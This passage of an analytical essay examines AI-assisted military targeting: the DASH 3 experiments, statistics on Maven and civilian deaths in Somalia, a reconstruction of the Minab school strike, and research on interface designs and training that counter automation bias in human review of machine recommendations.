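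Volume was an even bigger issue in the second experiment. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At those rates, a set of 300 options would contain about 90 invalid ones before the adjustment and fewer than 30 after it, and a person or other software would have to find them.

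Some of the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gives an example in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A hurried officer could easily approve that choice, since the weapon would otherwise suit the target.

The third experiment produced the most striking comparison, but 97 per cent was the best tool's score, and 48 per cent was typical of people working on unfamiliar problems. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, adds that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed several reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had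 deliberately put participants under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of briefing documents, but people tended to forget the contents under pressure. The winning company had reformatted the documents so that its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

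I think DASH 3 is good evidence that software can plan faster and better than overloaded people when someone has prepared its data. It isn't evidence about misidentification, because planners choose a weapon, a route and supporting aircraft for a target they have been told is there. Their plan can be tactically valid even if the target is a misidentified bakery.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That is closer to real targeting, but the published account contains no error rates.

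### Somalia before and after Maven

Civilian death counts are the only measure so far that comes from years of actual strikes. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years on either side of that date. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, except the deaths per strike and the ratios, which are calculated from it.

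| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If civilian deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than the earlier strikes did. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

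The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk had been constant and the strikes independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any software. The "before" period also includes some months under the looser rules,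 which makes the comparison even less reliable.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need a comparison area where the rules changed in the same way but the software did not arrive. They could then calculate

effect of Maven = change in Somalia − change in the comparison area

Deaths per strike rose by 0.13 in Somalia, but Maven's estimated effect depends on how much they rose in the comparison area. If they had risen by 0.05 there, the estimate would be that Maven added 0.08 deaths per strike, and if they had risen by 0.20, that it prevented 0.07. This method assumes that the two areas would have changed alike without Maven, which is doubtful for two different wars.

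The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software. In February 2024, after US strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Yet according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said it "did not know" whether the software had played a role. If the command has no record of this, nobody can tell which past strikes used AI.

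The death counts have weaknesses too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and that it has become harder to establish who carried out a given strike. Newer data may be worse because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The command had still acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December.

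Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reading of these data. Palantir maintains that Maven helps protect civilians, and the data don't refute that, because deaths might have risen further without it. But Maven could also affect the number of deaths without changing accuracy, because its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up strikes. If Maven contributed to the rise from 64 strikes to 153, some of the extra deaths were an effect of the software even if it never mislabelled anything.

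### A thousand targets in a day

The time available to check each target depends on the number of targets and the number of people checking them:

time per target = review teams × length of the campaign ÷ number of targets

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of more than one every 87 seconds. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 over the first 38 days.

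| | One review team | Twenty teams in parallel | Wrong strikes if 1% of approved targets are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds each | 29 minutes each | 10 |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | About 4 minutes each | 84 minutes each | 130 |

The table shows how much time the teams would have to recheck each target during the campaign if they worked around the clock and did nothing else. These are not measured review times. Planners had surely prepared many of the targets long before the war, and the number of teams is not public. Twenty-nine minutes is enough to open a recent image and compare it with the record, but eighty-six seconds is probably only enough to read a summary.

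Maven's staffing figures make the lower end of this range more plausible than it once was. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the XVIII Airborne Corps' first test of the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. Suppose the corps' 20-person cell and the 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion each handled 1,000 targets in a day, with half their members on duty at any time. The larger cell would have 24 hours of staff time for each target, and the smaller cell about 14 minutes.

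Much of the lost time had been spent collecting data, but during some of it a person might have noticed that a record looked wrong. A command could restore that time by keeping the larger staff and assigning the extra people only to checking.

The 1 per cent rate in the table is an assumption, chosen because it sounds small. At the 10 per cent error rate that the Israeli army reportedly accepted for Lavender, 1,000 strikes would include about 100 wrong ones. A command would need an error rate of 0.1 per cent or lower to expect no more than one wrong strike in 1,000.

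Checking whether a force meets such a standard means investigating many strikes afterwards. If 1 per cent of strikes are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen strikes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So investigators who examined 300 strikes and found no mistakes could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. To be as confident that it was below 0.1 per cent, they would need to examine about 3,000 strikes and find no mistakes. For each strike, they would have to establish who or what was actually there.

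## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outsiders have largely established who was at the school. The missile seems to have hit the building that planners had chosen. They chose it because an old record listed it as part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

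### The attack and its victims

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reconstructs the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40. When the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* places the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45, when many children were still waiting to be picked up.

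Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security counted three and reported that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children after the first. Bloomberg's investigation counted two, and the Associated Press could not verify a number. A gap between missiles might have given someone a chance to look at the result of the first and stop the rest. Nobody has said publicly whether the missiles were programmed in advance to arrive one after another.

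The death tolls also differ:

| Who counted | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, 168 at most | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 168 or 182 | Most of them, or 168 |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175 | Most of them |

Airwars, which records civilian harm, has the firmest figures because it identified victims by name. All the children it identified were 13 or younger, and 26 of the 34 adults worked at the school. The prosecutor's figures come from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). News reports differ on state media's number. The Associated Press gives 168 as the total, while *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) gives 168 children and 14 adults.

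### Official statements and unnamed sources

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks. In July he conceded that "it is possible" old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. The closest thing to an official admission came on 19 May from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command. According to Shalev, he conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

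The military seems to have known much more than it said. Cohen's sources told him that the first two stages of the damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated American responsibility. An officer from outside Central Command then investigated and, according to lawmakers, submitted a report in April. Central Command has held it since. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that on 13 July members of Congress demanded its release. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

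By early July, nobody had ordered the expected third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviews all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. One of Cohen's sources called this "damage control". A US official gave a more innocent reason, that the inquiry had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. The official has a point, since the DIA supplied the faulty record. But Central Command also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

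Almost everything known about the cause of the strike comes from unnamed officials speaking to The New York Times, CNN, Bloomberg and a few others. Their accounts mostly agree, though several outlets may have spoken to the same people. The public evidence consists of satellite images, missile fragments, video of a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent base, and the names of the dead.

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). This does not mean that anyone meant to hit a school. The mission found failures "beyond mere negligence" in verifying the target and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It also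 found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

### A label older than the school

According to the preliminary findings, which The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, the mistake came from the target's code, the database entry that gives a site's function. The DIA gave Central Command a code that marked the school building as military, and officers there used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike.

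The code was once correct, because the building originally belonged to the base. A fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images also show that the watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard. On the day of the strike, any image from that month would have been within the 90-day limit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set in 2015 for imagery used in collateral estimates.

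The planners may have had a much older picture. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery in use was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and playground were already there by then. If the report is right, the imagery's age was not the main problem, because even the old picture was inconsistent with the label.

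A label like this acts as a very strong prior. An analyst who is 99 per cent sure that a building is military starts with odds of 99 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sports field is five times as likely at a school as at a base. Seeing one cuts the odds to about 20 to 1, or a 95 per cent probability. Four independent clues of that strength would together be 625 times as likely at a school, and the probability that the building is a school would rise to 86 per cent. An analyst who explained away the field, the entrances, the painted walls and the missing watchtowers one at a time could therefore keep the old label, even though the four clues together should have led them to drop it.

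That calculation assumes that somebody studied the picture. Perhaps nobody did, and the label was the only information anyone used rather than a prior that outweighed the evidence. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school, which fits either explanation. The difference matters for prevention, because training analysts to interpret images more sceptically helps only if they look at the images.

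The base was also a low priority for the DIA, which kept the record. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators were still trying to establish why they hadn't.

### The note that never reached the database

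In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. The US official who spoke to the Associated Press said the analyst had identified the building as a school.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The DIA is replacing it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

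The note was lost through a failure to share information, much like the one on the USS Gettysburg, whose crew also lacked data that others had. Neither automation bias nor expectation can explain the loss, because the analyst interpreted the evidence correctly and nobody further along received the correction, so they could not have rejected it.

The Decoder reports that the military later reviewed the building several times without correcting its record. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If he means validation in the doctrinal sense, this is less surprising, because reviewers at that step assume the building's description is correct.

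Vetting does test the description, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Even if Central Command did request it, vetting might not have caught the error, because agencies that compared the target folder with the same MIDB entry would have repeated the entry's mistake.

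### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The old record apparently carried a warning. CNN reported on 7 July that messages in the target database had warned users that intelligence on some Iranian sites was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. Both MIDB and MARS flagged this. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) adds that a senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list. Two of the three sources who described the warnings to CNN said that senior commanders had bypassed them for "expediency".

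Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's report, describes Pentagon leaders pressing officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts couldn't update every record in time, so they started with mobile targets that could directly threaten American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many fixed sites for later. Some records for those sites were more than ten years old when the war began.

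Bypassing these warnings was the opposite of automation bias, because the officers rejected correct automated advice not to rely on a record. This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, which usually comes from distrust, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the officers thought the warnings were wrong. They seem to have judged that re-vetting would take too long.

The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, not the presence of a school. If the same warning appears on hundreds of records and most of the sites are unchanged, it does little to help an officer find a site that has changed. An officer who has bypassed it many times without visible harm may stop paying attention to it.

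Even so, checking might not have taken very long. Suppose that 2,000 records carried a warning and that checking each one against a recent image took half an hour. That is 1,000 hours of work, or ten hours each for 100 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, though many were busy with mobile targets. Commanders could also have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's target list. Waiting has a military disadvantage, because boats and crews leave a base once a war starts. But for a building that planners believed to be part of a base, it is hard to see how this could outweigh the risk of relying on a ten-year-old description.

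The legal argument depends partly on these warnings. Just Security's analysis, which relied on the preliminary findings, concluded that the strike probably violated the duty to verify targets but was unlikely to meet the Rome Statute's standard for a war crime, because nobody in the chain appeared to know about the school. It also concluded that commanders would be difficult to prosecute unless someone had specifically warned them of the wrong label. CNN later described less specific warnings, which told officers that the description might be wrong but not what was really there. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded, without relying on any such warning, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

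### The reviewers who had gone

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, puts the cut at about 90 per cent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

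This removed a check that was independent of the others. Target developers look for military sites, while civilian-harm staff look for schools, clinics and mosques, often in different data, so the two groups are less likely to make the same mistake. Information about the school was easy to find and had been online for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

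The number of reviewers also mattered. If each of 1,000 targets needed ten minutes of review, a team of ten could review them all in about 17 hours, while one person would need about 167 hours, or nearly a week of continuous work.

But the cuts can be only part of the explanation. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, but also that everyone knew the list was out of date while he worked there. By then the school had been on the site for years, and the target record had been wrong the whole time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A full team in 2026 would have been more likely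 to find the school, but might still have missed it.

### The dispute over AI

People suspected AI almost immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March that the strike was raising questions about AI's role. On the same day, The New York Times wrote that investigators had considered AI models and other data software as possible causes. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error.

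A week later, Albergotti made the same case in more detail in Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the base would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, rather than buildings already on a list.

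This account is plausible and agrees with the other evidence about the DIA's code, but much of it describes how such targets normally go through the system, not what anyone saw happen to this one. It also addresses only whether AI misidentified the school, and the software could have contributed without identifying anything.

According to Erfan's summary, sources for Bloomberg's September investigation, including officials involved in the unpublished review, described three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, the staffing cuts, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had reduced the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. Headlines that the Pentagon "blames AI", such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System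 for Deadly US Strike* (2026), go too far. That article's own description lists AI as one of three reported factors.

If staff checked less because they expected Maven to warn them, that was an omission error. Published accounts cite unnamed officials as saying that staff had this expectation, but don't show that anyone skipped a check because of it. Staff with only minutes for each target might have skipped the check anyway. To separate the effect of the expectation from that of time pressure, investigators would need to know whether the same people, given the same amount of time, opened fewer records when using Maven than they had without it.

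The claim that Maven did not warn anyone and CNN's report that the databases did can both be true if different people used different screens. An officer approving entries in the target database would have seen the message about old intelligence. If that message did not carry over to Maven, someone who later worked on the same target there might have seen no warning and could reasonably have taken that as a sign that the record was current. No published account confirms this sequence, but it would explain how commanders could ignore a warning while their staff, seeing none, trusted the record.

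Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added checks for such deficiencies to Maven. Both this denial and the claim of over-reliance could be true, because Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while staff believed that it did more, much as the Gettysburg's crew trusted a friend-or-foe system that wasn't working. In that case, the fault lies in what the command taught its staff about the software or in what Palantir told the command, neither of which is public.

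Nobody has established whether Maven nominated the school. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes Claude as helping to identify points of interest, not creating targets directly. The two descriptions can be reconciled. If an officer had asked the combined system for a list of naval facilities, the kind of request Klare describes, the school's code could have led the software to include it. Maven would then have suggested a target that people had listed years before.

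Such a suggestion could still do harm. Just Security warns that software might give an old classification a "false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a target in a new, ranked list may assume it was recently assessed, when the software has only sorted old entries. Maven's logs, if Central Command kept them, should show whether the school appeared in such a list, who opened its record and for how long.

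### Whether it could have happened without AI

A similar mistake happened in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because "our work force has been spread thin". Accounts of the Minab strike describe all of the same problems. The wrong label, the lost note, the bypassed warnings and the staffing cuts did not require AI either, so the strike could have happened without it.

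Software might have prevented the mistake. Albergotti argues that AI was unlikely to make it, because AI can compare many satellite images and search public sources faster than people can. The military already had computer vision that could detect changes between images, but reviewers commonly sent a target for that analysis only after noticing something odd themselves. Reviewers who believed the label had no reason to request the analysis, so the tool was least likely to be used on the targets where it was most needed. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, who says that in his experience such harm often came from unchallenged assumptions. He warns that if AI merely copies existing tasks, "it can speed up that type of error".

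The most likely way AI made the outcome worse was by speeding up targeting. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. Without Maven, Central Command would have needed far more people to prepare that many targets, or would have struck fewer on the first day. One of those extra people might have recognised a playground, or a shorter list might have left out a fixed site that analysts considered a low priority for updating.

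Even a short delay could have saved most of the victims. Iran ordered its schools to close at 10:15 that morning, so the classrooms would probably have been empty if a missile had hit the building a day later. It isn't known whether a slower campaign would have postponed this target, because nobody outside the military has seen where it stood on the list.

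## Designs and rules meant to keep the human check effective

A senior officer had to approve any target before it went on a strike list, but the school in Minab still ended up on one. Researchers have tested several ways to make such checks more effective, mostly in medicine, aviation and laboratory tasks. Some designs that reduce one kind of error increase another.

### Answering before the machine

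An analyst can look at an image and record "missile store", "civilian" or "can't tell" before the classifier's label appears. This should reduce commission errors, because the analyst has to examine the evidence and starts from their own answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people who made decisions about meals with a simulated AI. In one design, participants decided before seeing the AI's answer; in another, they had to wait for the answer; and in a third, they saw it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an armed force that chooses software by user preference may reject the designs that best reduce over-reliance.

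In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback to having people record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. Radiologists who did this agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Answering first did not make them slower.

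The design therefore reduces commission errors but increases algorithm aversion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gets 10 labels in 100 wrong, and that answering first lowers the analyst's acceptance of wrong labels from 60 to 40 per cent and of correct ones from 95 to 88 per cent. For every 100 labels, the analyst then makes two fewer commission errors but rejects about six more correct labels. This is an improvement if acting on a wrong label is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That is usually the case for a fixed target such as a building, because someone can look at it again after it is rejected.

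Armed forces use classifiers because nobody can look at every image. When the software selects the images, the analyst already knows that it found something in each one. A command could mix in images that the classifier had passed over, without telling the analyst which they were. Adding 25 of these to every 100 nominations would increase review time by a quarter, but it would also give the command an estimate of what the software misses.

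Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is not enough when they can't look at the evidence again. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants answered first and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed.

### Evidence, its age and the machine's doubts

A screen could list the evidence instead of a conclusion such as "missile store, 94 per cent". It might show the night traffic seen on Tuesday, an intercepted call from March and a function code that someone entered in 2012. The user then has to combine the evidence, and may notice that the most important item is also the oldest. In the simulated command post described earlier, a mistake by the more reliable software did less damage when the software only organised information than when it recommended a decision. Combining the evidence takes time, however, which an air-defence crew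 may not have.

Showing the age of a record is useful only if people act on it. The databases used for the Minab strike reportedly showed warnings that some intelligence was old, and commanders bypassed them. A stronger design is a hard stop, which keeps a target off the strike list until someone attaches a recent image.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a hard stop, an almost unavoidable block, on hospital doctors who tried to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously when taken together. It produced the desired response 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the usual warning. But it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed the drugs, and the researchers ended the trial early. A hard stop in a targeting system would need an exception for urgent cases, such as a missile launcher that is about to fire. The system could require a named officer to sign for each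 exception, which would record who bypassed each warning.

Showing people how reliable the software is can help them decide which advice to check. Soldiers with the rifle-mounted identification aid relied on it more appropriately once they knew its error rate. But an overall rate doesn't identify the doubtful cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with a decision aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

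The confidence figure has to be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten labels marked "90 per cent" should be right. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program failed this test badly when testers changed its sensor. Developers therefore have to recheck calibration for each new sensor and region.

Good calibration can also save work. Suppose 1,000 nominations include 50 wrong ones, and 40 of these are among the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. Reviewers who check only those 200 can find up to four-fifths of the mistakes in a fifth of the time. They will never open the other ten, which have higher scores. An old database label that the software treats as fact produces this kind of high-confidence mistake, so reviewers should also check some cases chosen at random.

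### Explanations and forced reasons

More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to approve strikes proposed by AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations also help people reject bad advice from an AI about as accurate as they are. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI.

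Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They relied on the advice too much when it was hard to check, and less when the explanation made a mistake easy to see or when they stood to earn more. This fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

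An explanation in targeting software should help the analyst check the recommendation faster. A sentence such as "regular truck movements suggest weapons storage" sounds persuasive but doesn't help with that check, and a language model can write one like it for any target, including a wrong one. A link to the video of the trucks is more useful because the analyst might see, for example, a bakery's name on their doors.

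Designers can also make users write down why they accept a recommendation, to prevent approval by habit. The best support for this comes from research on accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other things did not help. An officer who has to justify the number of targets processed may therefore check no more carefully than before.

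The evidence for structured reasoning is weaker. Intelligence agencies teach a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists rival explanations and looks for evidence against each. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in it skipped some steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

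The wording of the prompt probably matters. To answer "Why is this a valid target?", an analyst has to build a case for the strike, whereas "What would you expect to see here if this were a school, and have you looked for it?" requires a search for contrary evidence. Answering either question at one minute per target would take about 17 hours of staff time for 1,000 targets, and analysts under pressure may paste the same answer every time. Requiring a reason only for rejection is the worst arrangement, because it makes acceptance easier.

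### Training with a machine that fails

Most training introduces users to software that works. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) showed some of their 24 participants rare wrong diagnoses from an automated aid while they learned to run a simulated industrial process. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency. People who checked least were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis.

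The effect may fade during months of correct advice, partly because people overlook things they seldom encounter. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer looking for rare mistakes in good software faces the same problem.

Airport security partly addresses the rarity of real threats by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A targeting cell could put known mistakes into its review queue in the same way. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the cell could measure how many they catch during their normal work. A safeguard would have to ensure that no planted case could ever reach a weapon. Too many planted cases could also teach reviewers to reject good advice.

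Training has to reach a fast-growing number of people. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. One day of failure training for each of them would take about 800,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. That is a lot of time, but a command could start with the much smaller number who nominate, vet or approve targets.

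### A reviewer told to look for the school

Everyone in the usual process is trying to establish that a target is valid. A separate reviewer can instead look for a fact that would disqualify it, such as a clinic's telephone listing. This addresses confirmation bias, because the reviewer succeeds by finding contrary evidence. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff did something like this before the cuts that preceded the Iran war, and software can now do part of the work.

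Palantir had built a version, the Collateral Concern Check, before Minab. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the tool, which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always searches the official no-strike list, and commanders choose the radius, any other data to search and how many times to run it. Optional AI tools can also look for signs of civilians in photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports, and a user then confirms or rejects what they find.

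If Central Command had run this search on the Minab site using data that included Iranian business listings, the school should have appeared. If the search had used only the no-strike list, the school might not have appeared, because that list was out of date. It is not publicly known whether anyone ran the search there.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more open-source information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a mistake that one command notices may still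 be there when the next command uses them.

These checks address the known causes of the Minab error fairly directly. They could also make existing software that compares old and new satellite images more useful. Before the strike, reviewers commonly requested this comparison only after noticing something odd, but the software can run it on every target.

No published figures show how many errors the new checks find or how many false alarms they raise. Palantir also has a commercial reason to promote them. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it expects in a divided Washington.

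A second model is independent only if it can be right when the first is wrong, and this depends more on its data than on who built it. Two models from different companies that both use the Defense Intelligence Agency's old function code will both label the school a barracks. A single model that compares the code with a public map might detect the conflict. The Decoder describes a similar proposal in which an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to review.

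Public data also contain errors, and an enemy could label an arms depot as a clinic. A conflict with a map should therefore trigger a closer look rather than remove the target automatically.

Consolidating systems may make independent checks rarer. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Some of those systems probably shared sources, but keeping them separate gave users a chance to notice when they disagreed.

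The checks also create a risk of a new omission error. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before it could. Now that it can, more people will have reason to assume that intelligence without a flag is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 targets include ten with wrong records. People who check every record catch half of the errors. The software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound records, and people recognise every real error that it flags.

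| Arrangement | Records people check | Wrong records caught | Wrong records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, people check everything | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Software with separate data flags 80% of errors, people check only flags | 58 | 8 | 2 |
| Software with mostly the same data flags 30% of errors, people check only flags | 53 | 3 | 7 |
| The same weak software, but people also check everything else | 1,000 | 6.5 on average | 3.5 on average |

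The weak software gives better results than human review alone if people keep checking, and worse results if they stop. Reviewers can't tell from their screens whether they have the strong or the weak version, because both produce 50 to 60 flags.

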